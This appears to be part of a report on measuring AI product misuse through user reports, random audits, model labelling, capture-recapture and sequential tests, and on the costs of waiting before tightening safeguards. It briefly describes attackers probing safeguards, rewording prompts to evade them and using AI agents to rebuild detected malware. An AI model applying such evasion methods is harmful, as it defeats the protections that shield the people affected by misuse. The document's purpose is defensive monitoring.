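A random audit avoids reporting bias because it doesn't rely on anyone complaining. Social media companies run these audits continuously and publish the result as prevalence, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers label a sample of views from Facebook and Instagram. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views were of prohibited nudity or sexual activity, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

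Precision is the main difficulty because it depends on how many harmful cases the sample contains. An estimate based on k cases has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so a provider needs about 96 cases to be within 20% of the truth with 95% confidence. In the chatbot example, finding 96 cases would require reviewing about 96,000 conversations if misuse were common (1,000 harmful uses per million) and 960,000 if it were rare (100 per million). The audit in the second section could be much smaller because it only had to distinguish between rates of 100 and 1,000 per million.

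An audit that finds no harm is also weak evidence that harm is rare. If an audit of n conversations finds none, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 conversations, that limit is about 1,500 per million, which is higher than the "common" rate. For this reason, Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest violations.

AI companies have studied rare behaviour with much larger samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study of unwanted behaviour by its models, used about 200,000 conversations for each of three models and 700,000 for a fourth. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140. The sample size needed also depends on whether users or messages are sampled. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT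 responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do, so a random sample of messages would have to be seven times as large as a sample of users to include as many cases.

### Sampling where harm is likely

A provider can find more cases for the same money by reviewing suspicious conversations at a higher rate and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose misuse is common, and a classifier marks 20,000 of the million conversations as high-risk. These contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful uses, and the other 980,000 conversations contain 200. The provider reviews 1,000 conversations from each group.

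| | High-risk | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful uses found, on average | 40 | 0.2 |
| Each one found counts as | 20 | 980 |

The estimate is correct on average, since 40 × 20 + 0.2 × 980 is about 1,000. Its typical error is about 460 harmful uses, compared with about 710 for a simple random audit of 2,000 conversations. The improvement is modest even though the reviewers find 20 times as many cases, because most of the remaining error comes from harm the classifier misses. The provider has to keep reviewing ordinary conversations, because otherwise it would measure only the misuse it already knows how to detect.

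*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It selects images with a probability based on their views and a risk score, then divides each image's contribution to the prevalence estimate by that probability. Using the risk scores made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but relying on them most heavily made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did.

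Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, which lets it detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. A language model does most of the labelling, for about 95% less than human review. If the chatbot provider could cut its cost from $10 to 50 cents a conversation without losing accuracy, the audit of 20,000 conversations in the second section would have a net gain of about $170,000 instead of a $20,000 loss. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests the two measure different things.

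### When labelling errors outnumber real cases

Labels from a model can be badly misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, it will flag 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. A provider that counted all 1,090 as harmful would overestimate the amount of misuse by a factor of about 11.

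If the provider knows both error rates, it can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, a standard correction from medical testing:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (share of harm recognised − false-positive rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 100 harmful uses per million. But the provider must know the false-positive rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate about 210 per million. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random subset of the model's labels and treat sudden rises in prevalence as suspect until staff have reviewed them.

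Word lists can overcount harm. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of abusive messages to chatbots, reports an audit in which only 1.3% of the messages flagged by a word list as hateful were actually hateful. Changes in human review can also shift the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in prohibited nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

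Even a perfect reviewer lacks the facts needed to identify some misuse. Someone looking at an edited photograph of a woman in a bikini can't tell whether she agreed to the edit. Auditors checking a random sample of images from the photo-editing feature could count sexualised images of real-looking people, but they would have to guess how many were made without consent.

### Surveys of users and victims

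Researchers can survey people about consent and about harm that happened away from the product. They can also ask those who were harmed whether they reported it, and so estimate from one survey both how common the harm is and how often people report it. Instagram's survey, described in the third section, worked partly because the experiences it covered were so common.

Surveys have the same difficulty with rare harms as automated labels do. Suppose one person in 10,000 has been the subject of a fake nude image made with a particular chatbot. A survey of 10,000 people would reach one of them on average. If only 0.1% of the others misread the question or blamed the wrong system, they would add about 10 false cases. Even a survey the size of Instagram's, with almost 240,000 people, would find about 24 real victims and 240 false cases.

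A survey will also miss victims who don't know that the image exists or which product made it. The provider would therefore do better to survey people already identified as victims, for example through a helpline, and ask what they did next. This can give a reporting rate but not the total number of victims, and it will overstate the rate if people who contact helplines are more likely than other victims to contact the provider.

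### Automated analysis of conversations

Clio, the Anthropic system mentioned in the second section, uses a model to summarize each conversation, then groups similar conversations based on the summaries. It labels the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy that staff can browse (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

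That accuracy applies to broad topics in artificial data, so it doesn't measure how well Clio detects misuse. Its safety results are more relevant, and include a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. A reviewer who read a few of those conversations in a random audit would probably have judged them harmless, and nobody would have had a reason to report them.

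Clio can also help check other detectors. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. In other groups, the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and descriptions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio can't identify an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it detects patterns across many conversations. It also can't show what a user intended or what happened after a conversation, and it can't rule out any kind of misuse. A provider that finds no suspicious group of conversations has therefore learned little about rare harms.

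Privacy protections make rare misuse even harder to see. For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, although Anthropic's safety staff use a version without that limit. These protections have no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tests whether an attacker can extract private information from Clio's output. *Urania* (2025) presents a newer system with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Google researchers applied it to requests for the company's Nano Banana image tool in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), without viewing individual conversations or images. The photo-editing provider could use the same method to learn how many requests involve swimwear or celebrities, but the method would also hide a single serious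 case, because it is designed to hide the effect of any one conversation.

### Using duplicate reports

A provider can learn something about the reporting rate from the reports themselves if several people report the same event. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, developed this method for problems with street trees in New York. The city doesn't know about a fallen branch until someone reports it, so few reports from a neighbourhood could mean few fallen branches or few people who bother to report them. The first report establishes that the problem exists. Any later reports of the same problem then show how readily people there report:

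reports per day = number of further reports / total days observed after the first report

Liu and colleagues stop counting reports of a problem when the city inspects it or after a fixed period. They assume that reports of a problem arrive independently at a constant rate, so the average wait for a first report is one divided by that rate. In their New York data, the estimated wait for a serious hazard was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to notice, the estimated wait was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens.

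Suppose the photo-editing provider follows 20 publicly posted fake images, each from its first report until its removal. Over a combined 100 days, the images receive 10 further reports, a rate of 0.1 a day. At that rate, an image that stays online for 5 days has a 39% chance of receiving at least one report (1 − e^(−0.5)). If 30 such images have been reported, the provider would estimate that there were about 76 in all.

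Liu and colleagues warn that the method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. Much misuse is private in this sense. If a fake image circulates in one group chat, its members may leave it to one person to complain, and the provider would wrongly infer that people rarely report such images. The provider could also overestimate how often people report images that have drawn no reports yet, because images that have drawn one are probably more visible.

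Even for street trees, the simple model didn't fit well by itself. Liu and colleagues' main New York model includes an allowance for incidents that draw no further reports, which covers about 66% of them. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) estimated neighbourhood reporting rates during storms by another method, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs, partly because the two studies used different data. Liu and colleagues' method is probably most useful to AI providers for comparing how quickly people report different kinds of public content.

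### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch are marked. A provider can do the same with two lists of harmful uses. Suppose its 30 reports are all genuine, a classifier has separately found 40 harmful edits, and 6 edits are on both lists. Since people reported 6 of the 40 edits that the classifier found, the estimated reporting rate is 15%. The 30 reports then imply a total of 30 / 0.15 = 200. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

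total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

A version called the Chapman estimate corrects a bias that arises with small numbers. It gives (31 × 41) / 7 − 1, or about 181.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an edit's chance of being on the other. That assumption is unlikely to hold for misuse, because blatant cases are easier for both people and classifiers to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful edits, and people and the classifier each catch half of the obvious ones but only 1% of the subtle ones.

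| | Harmful edits | Reported | Found by classifier | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Subtle | 800 | 8 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 | 108 | About 50 |

The formula gives 108 × 108 / 50, or about 233, less than a quarter of the true number. The provider would also conclude that people report 46% of harmful edits, when they report only 11%. If the two sources tend to catch different kinds of misuse, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

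The provider can't detect this problem by looking at the result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a related method on three incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. When the logs lost entries independently, the 95% intervals contained the true number of actions about 95% of the time. In one test, entries were a fifth more likely to go missing if they recorded actions that one of the logs couldn't capture. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although they were hardly any wider.

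The same objection applies to combining public incident databases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both rely heavily on news coverage, and they define incidents differently. Their overlap could at best help estimate how many incidents reached the news, which is far fewer than happened.

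### Combining reports with a random sample

A provider can make capture–recapture reliable by using a random audit as the second list. Random selection doesn't depend on how visible a harmful use is or whether anyone reported it, so the lists are independent even if the reports are badly unrepresentative. Epidemiologists call the random sample an anchor stream.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied this design to breast cancer patients in Atlanta. One source was a set of reports of patients whose cancer had returned. The other was a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records staff checked. When the size of the sample is known, a simple estimate is

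total = reported cases + (unreported cases found in the sample / share sampled)

Suppose the chatbot provider has 50 genuine reports from a million conversations, and a random audit of 2,000 of them finds 2 harmful uses that nobody reported. The audit covers 0.2% of conversations, so the estimated total is 50 + 2/0.002 = 1,050 harmful uses, which implies a reporting rate of about 4.8%. This estimate is very rough because the audit found only 2 cases.

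The reports add little precision to the audit. If people report 5% of harmful uses, including the reports in the formula reduces the audit's typical error by about 2.5%. If people reported half of harmful uses, the error would fall by about 29%.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out four conditions for the design. Researchers must choose the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, match results to individuals, have almost no refusals, and use a test that makes no errors. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the method to imperfect tests. A provider can easily sample after the month ends, and sampling stored conversations avoids refusals. Matching reports to conversations is harder, because a victim who reports an image may be unable to identify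 the conversation that produced it.

### Which groups appear too often in the reports?

Sometimes a provider can act without knowing the total amount of harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test for whether a group appears in reports more often than its share of the population would suggest. Three of the four authors also worked on the proposal for aggregated reporting discussed in the first two sections. The idea rests on a simple relation:

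share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. Relative reporting is the group's reports per harmful event, including false reports, divided by the same figure for everyone.

Suppose accounts less than a week old make 20% of photo edits but 35% of the edits that people report. Their share of reported edits is 1.75 times their share of all edits. If a harmful edit from a new account is at most 1.25 times as likely to be reported as the average harmful edit, the harm rate for new accounts must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The provider could use this to justify restricting new accounts without knowing whether people report 5% of harmful edits or 0.5%, as long as it can set a limit on how much reporting differs between groups.

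Reports arrive one at a time, and a provider that repeats an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use tests that allow for continuous checking. In one, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. The test sets the odds so that the gambler can't expect to make money unless the group's share of reports exceeds a chosen limit. If the gambler becomes rich, the group's share probably exceeds the limit.

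For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of users and the limit is twice its expected share, or 20% of reports. At one possible stake, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If half do, the money typically grows by about 20% per report, turning $1 into $290 after about 31 reports. In a fair game, the chance of $1 ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. A provider testing 29 groups at once could therefore raise an alarm at $290 and keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. The actual test adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

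### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The table gives the number of reports each test needed before it flagged men aged 18 to 29, whom every test flagged before the other group of young men.

| Test | Limit of 2 times the expected share | 2.5 times | 3 times |
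|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate test | 34 | 49 | 70 |
| Betting test | 61 | 69 | 80 |
| Exact version of the approximate test | 69 | 74 | 111 |

The fastest result would have come on 22 February 2021. The tests took 241 to 612 reports to flag boys aged 12 to 17, partly because regulators did not authorise vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

These results show that a small number of biased reports can be enough to identify a group at higher risk. But the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. A provider watching many kinds of misuse at once would need more reports to keep false alarms equally rare.

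In a second experiment, reporting differed more between groups. Dai and colleagues took data on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage, and simulated which of them would complain. They wanted to detect wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of applicants with a healthy ratio of debt to income. In one simulation, applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, and one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as average. With the limit at 1.6 times the expected share, the approximate test first flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. The bound still held, but it guaranteed only a relative risk of at least about 0.6 (1.6 / 2.7), which is too low to be of much use.

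The mortgage tests also needed many more reports. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test took an average of 638 reports to flag a group at a limit of 1.2, and about 16,400 at a limit of 1.8. At 30 reports a month, the photo-editing provider would need about 21 months to collect 638.

The method also requires a known reference population. A provider knows what share of edits come from new accounts, but it probably doesn't know what share of the people in the photographs are teenagers or teachers, so it can't tell whether those groups appear too often among victims. Because the test compares groups, it can't measure total harm. If misuse doubled in every group, each group's share of reports would stay the same and the test wouldn't detect the increase.

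### Should the provider pay for more reports or a better reporting rate?

A provider that wants to estimate the harm rate can compare its two main sources of error. If it has R genuine reports, chance variation in the count causes a typical error of about 1/√R. Error in the reporting rate adds to this, and for moderate errors the two combine roughly as

total error² = 1/R + (error in reporting rate)²

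With 30 reports and a reporting rate known to within about 50%, the total error is about 53%. Doubling the number of reports to 60 reduces it only to 52%, while halving the error in the reporting rate instead reduces it to 31%. The random error in a count of R reports is about 1/√R. Once this is smaller than the error in the reporting rate, which happens here after 4 reports, a better estimate of the rate usually reduces the total error more than additional reports do. More reports can still help to discover new harms or compare groups.

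For the chatbot decision, a random audit is probably the best general complement to reports, because it measures the harm rate directly and doesn't depend on victims noticing the harm. The provider should read the reports first, since they are free. If the reporting rate is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, as in the previous section, the reports alone are worth $90,000. If about 50 arrive, misuse is clearly common, and if none or one arrives, it is very probably rare. An audit would waste money in either case. If the count is in between, which happens about half the time, a 2,000-conversation audit is worth more than its $20,000 cost. This plan is worth about $134,000 after paying for the audits, compared with $98,000 for an audit without reports.

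The provider could instead estimate the reporting rate by interviewing victims. Suppose 5 reports have arrived, and the provider can interview 100 people harmed in this way, found through a source unrelated to reporting. On average, 5 of them will have reported the harm if the rate is 5%, and 0.5 if it is 0.5%. If the provider tightens the safeguard when at most one of the 100 had reported the harm, the interviews are worth about $156,000, slightly more than an audit of 4,000 conversations and far more than another month of reports. The provider can reuse the measured rate in later months, as long as the report form and public awareness of it don't change much.

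The interviews work only if victims know they were harmed. Suppose 5% of those interviewed had reported the harm, but only one victim in ten finds out about it. The true reporting rate is then 0.5%, and misuse is common if there are 5 reports. A provider that relied on the interviews would conclude that misuse was rare and leave the safeguard unchanged. Interviews may be the better use of money for harms that people usually notice, such as fraud, but the provider should pay for the audit when the harm is fake images that their subjects may never see.

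## What does it cost to keep monitoring and to wait?

So far, the provider has paid $10 for each conversation it reviews and nothing for waiting. In practice, monitoring also takes computing power, leads to false accusations and reduces users' privacy. While the provider waits for more reports, people may keep using its product to harm others.

### Staff and computing

The largest platforms spend billions of dollars on this work. By 2021, Facebook had spent $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 US election, or about $2.7 billion a year, and had 40,000 people working in these areas, according to Wagner (2021), *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later gave the UK Parliament the same staffing figure. TikTok spends more than $2 billion a year on protecting teenagers and supporting creators, according to Asia Business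 Daily's *Global Head of Trust and Safety Briefing*.

These totals don't help much in deciding whether to wait for another month of reports, because the companies would spend most of the money anyway. The provider needs to know which costs would rise if it kept collecting.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Report form, software, written guidance for reviewers | Very little, once they exist |
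| Reading and checking reports | Number of reports |
| Automated screening | Number of conversations |
| Appeals and wrongful bans | Number of people the provider acts against |
| Lost privacy | Number of conversations that staff read or the provider stores |

Suppose the report form and the team that runs it cost $30,000 a month, and each report costs $10 to read. If the provider would keep the form open anyway for other kinds of misuse, waiting for another 50 reports adds $500 in reading costs. The $30,000 matters when the provider decides whether to have a form at all, and the provider should then weigh it against everything the form is useful for.

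Monitoring can use a lot of computing power even if few reports arrive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reads the company's policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI limits this use by having small, fast classifiers pick out the content that needs a closer look. Only part of the 16% goes to gathering information, since the same model also blocks harmful output. Analysis that only looks for patterns can be far cheaper. Clio, for example, analyzed 100,000 conversations for under $50.

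### False accusations and lost privacy

A provider that acts against more people will usually accuse more of them wrongly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). By the 2026 period described in the first section, bans had grown about 17-fold and overturned bans about 42-fold, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, but the mix of cases may also have changed, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse bans.

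Human checks can reduce this cost. In a million conversations, the labelling model in the previous section correctly flagged 90 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 1,000 harmless ones. If the provider banned every flagged user and each wrongful ban did $100 of damage, the mistakes would cost about $100,000 a month. Having staff check every flag first, at $10 each, would cost about $11,000 a month.

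Monitoring reduces users' privacy even if nobody accuses them of anything. Staff may read their conversations, and a provider that stores conversations for longer has more that a government can demand or a hacker can steal. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and supplied data both times. It also received 20 requests for other account data, covering 55 accounts, and supplied data in response to seven. These numbers are small for a company that banned more than a million accounts in the same period, but a single disclosure can matter a great deal to the person affected.

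Some people may also stop asking a chatbot about their debts or an abusive partner if they think staff could read the conversation. Measurements of this effect are hard to find, but even a small effect could matter. If monitoring drove away a twentieth as much legitimate use as the tighter safeguard in the chatbot example, that would cost about $20,000 a month, as much as the audit of 2,000 conversations.

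### What monitoring achieves besides informing the decision

A report can also lead the provider to ban an offender, a benefit that an EVSI calculation leaves out. Suppose 5% of harmful uses lead to a report, and each report leads to a ban that prevents two more harmful uses that would have cost $1,000 each. The bans would save $10,000 a month if misuse were rare (5 reports) and $100,000 if it were common (50 reports). They would save this money even if the provider never changed the safeguard, but they would save less if banned users opened new accounts.

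Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. In the first half of 2026, 2,018 of its child-safety reports came from a classifier for abuse images not already on a list of known ones. Such a report could help the police find a child even if Anthropic learned nothing new about its policy from it.

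Monitoring can also speed up the response to a new problem. OpenAI can revise a policy and have its reasoning model apply it faster than it could retrain a classifier. A provider that stopped monitoring to save money would have to rebuild this capacity before it could react. EVSI therefore understates the value of monitoring as a whole. But these benefits are no reason to postpone the decision about the safeguard if the provider would keep monitoring either way.

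### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose early reports have raised the chatbot provider's probability that misuse is common from 30% to 40%, and the provider now has to plan for the next 12 months. The monthly costs are the same as before: $100,000 under the old policy if misuse is rare, $1 million under the old policy if it is common, and $400,000 under the tighter safeguard in either case. We also assume that one month of observation shows whether misuse is common, which is nearly right if the provider knows that 5% of harmful uses lead to a report.

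| Plan | Expected cost | Expected cost if common misuse costs $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy for 12 months | $5.52 million | $48.72 million |
| Tighten for good | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Keep for a month, then decide | $2.88 million | $6.48 million |
| Tighten for a month, then decide | $2.82 million | $2.82 million |

If the provider waits a month under the old policy, that month costs an average of 0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $460,000. The provider then knows the truth and chooses the cheaper option, which costs an average of 0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $400,000 = $220,000 a month. The remaining eleven months cost $2.42 million, for a total of $2.88 million.

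Waiting does much better than tightening permanently because there is a 60% chance that the misuse is rare, in which case the tighter safeguard wastes $300,000 a month. Learning whether the misuse is rare is therefore worth $180,000 for each of the remaining 11 months, or $1.98 million. Waiting costs the provider only $60,000, the difference between the average cost of a month under the old policy and the cost of a month under the tighter one.

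The cost of waiting rises quickly with the amount of harm. If "common" meant 10,000 harmful uses a month, costing $10 million, the month of waiting would cost $4.06 million on average, and the provider should tighten safeguards immediately. Waiting is cheaper than tightening them permanently as long as common misuse costs less than $5.8 million a month.

Tightening for a month costs $2.82 million in both cases because the safeguard prevents the harm while the provider learns. The provider pays $400,000 for the month and then the same $2.42 million as before. This plan works only if the provider can reverse the change and evidence keeps arriving under the tighter safeguard.

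### Delay in health economics

Health economists compare similar plans when a new treatment looks better than the existing one but the evidence is uncertain. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) compares adopting the treatment without more evidence, adopting it while running a trial, and delaying it while running a trial. If adopting the treatment corresponds to tightening the safeguard, these plans cost the chatbot provider $4.8 million, $2.82 million and $2.88 million, respectively.

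A follow-up, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), shows that analysts can calculate the value of being able to delay as an expected value of sample information (EVSI). When the decision is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting at once if the EVSI exceeds the full expected cost of the information, including what patients lose by not receiving the new treatment in the meantime.

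*Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) corrects a common mistake. Analysts had counted everyone outside the trial as benefiting from its results, including people whom doctors treated before the results were available. Leaving those people out lowers the EVSI, and a trial that delays the decision has the cost of the delay as well. We can see both effects if the chatbot provider needs m months to learn the truth:

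cost of waiting under the old policy = $2.64 million + $240,000 × m

cost of tightening while learning = $2.64 million + $180,000 × m

The year would cost $2.64 million if the provider knew the truth from the start. Waiting is cheaper than tightening safeguards permanently if the provider can learn the truth within nine months. If common misuse costs $10 million a month, the limit falls to about 17 days. A legal deadline for action may leave the provider even less time.

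Waiting is less attractive when the reporting rate is unknown, as in the fourth section. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, the month's count may not be enough to answer the question, and the expected cost of waiting rises from $2.88 million to about $3.9 million. That is still less than the cost of tightening safeguards permanently.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The provider doesn't have to wait a full month if the first few days provide enough evidence to decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a way to decide when to stop collecting data. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, Wald's test updates a likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the ratio leaves a range between two chosen limits, whereas an ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. The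 likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

With a known reporting rate of 5%, the chatbot provider expects 50 reports a month if misuse is common and 5 if it is rare. After n reports in t days of a 30-day month,

likelihood ratio = 10ⁿ × e^(−1.5t)

Each report multiplies the ratio by 10, and each day divides it by about 4.5. Suppose the provider tightens the safeguard once the ratio reaches 100 and decides to keep it as it is once the ratio falls to 1/100. It will tighten the safeguard if a third report arrives within the first day and a half, and decide to keep it as it is if no reports arrive for about three days. Otherwise, it keeps waiting.

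This rule takes an average of 2.3 days if misuse is common and 4.1 days if it is rare, with at most about a 1% chance of a wrong decision in each case. A fixed waiting period would have to last about eight days to have error rates that low. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates or lower needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. For the 12-month plan, using this rule reduces the expected cost of waiting from $2.88 million to about $2.70 million, even if the provider never revisits its decision, which is less than the $2.82 million for tightening safeguards for a full month.

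The provider still has to choose the limits, which should depend on the cost of each mistake. Wrongly keeping the old policy for a year would waste $7.2 million, whereas wrongly tightening it would waste $3.6 million, so the provider should probably require stronger evidence to keep the policy than to tighten it. Wald's test also assumes independent observations. If three people report the same image on the first day, a provider following the test will tighten the policy because of one harmful use. Duplicates distort the result more here than in a monthly count because the provider is acting on so few reports.

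### If relaxing the safeguard is costly

Tightening the safeguard first saves only $60,000 compared with waiting a full month, so a small cost of reversing it can cancel that saving. There is a 60% chance that misuse proves rare, in which case the provider will want to relax the safeguard. By then, some users may have left permanently for a competitor. If losing them costs more than $100,000, waiting under the old policy is cheaper. If it costs more than $3.3 million, the provider wouldn't relax the safeguard at all, because the cost would exceed everything it could save over the remaining 11 months.

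*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* describes the same two effects for medical treatments. A cost of reversal makes reversing less likely to be worthwhile and reduces the gain when it is. But when common misuse costs $10 million a month, waiting is so expensive that tightening first remains the better choice even with a large cost of reversal.

OpenAI describes using a version of this plan, often starting a new model with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks in use. Strict policies are probably easier to impose at launch than later, because users haven't yet come to depend on what the policies forbid. Relaxing a safeguard can also be difficult for reasons outside the calculation. If someone uses the relaxed product to do serious harm, people will blame whoever approved the change, but few will notice the legitimate uses that an unnecessary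 safeguard prevents.

### A tighter safeguard can remove the evidence

The safeguard in the example stops every harmful use, so the provider would receive no reports about new conversations, however much misuse people attempted. A month without reports would therefore not show whether the provider could safely relax the safeguard. Without other evidence, the provider would keep the tighter safeguard permanently, and the plan would cost $4.8 million instead of $2.82 million.

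By the two formulas above, waiting one month under the old policy is cheaper than tightening now if learning under the tighter safeguard takes more than about 40 days. The exception is when common misuse costs $10 million a month, because even tightening permanently is then cheaper than waiting.

If the provider has stored conversations from before the change, it can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of them while the tighter safeguard is in place. Victims may also continue to report images made before the change. But old conversations can't show how people would behave if the provider relaxed the safeguard again.

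A company can also count the attempts that its safeguard blocks. But a fall in blocked attempts is hard to interpret, because people may have given up, moved to another product or found wording that the safeguard doesn't recognise.

A more informative but more troubling option is to leave a random 10% of conversations under the old policy and audit them. In the original example, this would raise the month's expected cost only slightly, from $400,000 to $406,000. But the provider would knowingly allow an average of 46 harmful uses to measure how many there were. That might be defensible for spam, but it would be very hard to justify to someone shown in a fake nude image.

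### People who misuse the system adapt

Reports become less useful as people change how they misuse the system. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any malware that was detected. Less sophisticated misuse can also persist. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It removed about 3,700 ads a day, although it also sent legal letters to 46 advertisers.

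Suppose that in the 12-month example there is a 20% chance each month that people change their methods so much that the provider's evidence no longer applies, and that when this happens the provider notices and returns to the tighter safeguard. The information from a month of waiting would then be worth about $820,000 instead of $1.98 million. At the original cost of harm, waiting would still be cheaper than tightening for good. But it would become more expensive once common misuse cost more than $2.9 million a month, half the earlier limit of $5.8 million.

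Adaptation also reduces the value of collecting evidence slowly. A provider that combines a year of reports gets a larger sample, but the early reports may describe a method that nobody uses any more. A quick audit of recent conversations may be more useful, even if the sample is much smaller.

Tightening a safeguard can lose value in the same way. We assumed that the safeguard stops all the misuse for 12 months, which is optimistic if people can find a way around it in three. A provider should count only the harm it expects the safeguard to prevent before then, and compare that with the burden on legitimate users, which may last longer.

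### Harms that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses a related problem in environmental economics, whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. Developed land can't become wilderness again, so only preservation leaves people free to act on what they learn. This gives them an extra reason to preserve the land for now.

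This extra value is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, the OECD notes. If the chatbot provider could never relax a safeguard after tightening it, the quasi-option value of waiting a month would be the $1.98 million calculated above.

Irreversibility is a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves more options open. For misuse, that is often the tighter safeguard, so irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can't later add a safeguard to the copies people already have. It can more easily start by offering the model only through its own service, then release it for download after learning more.

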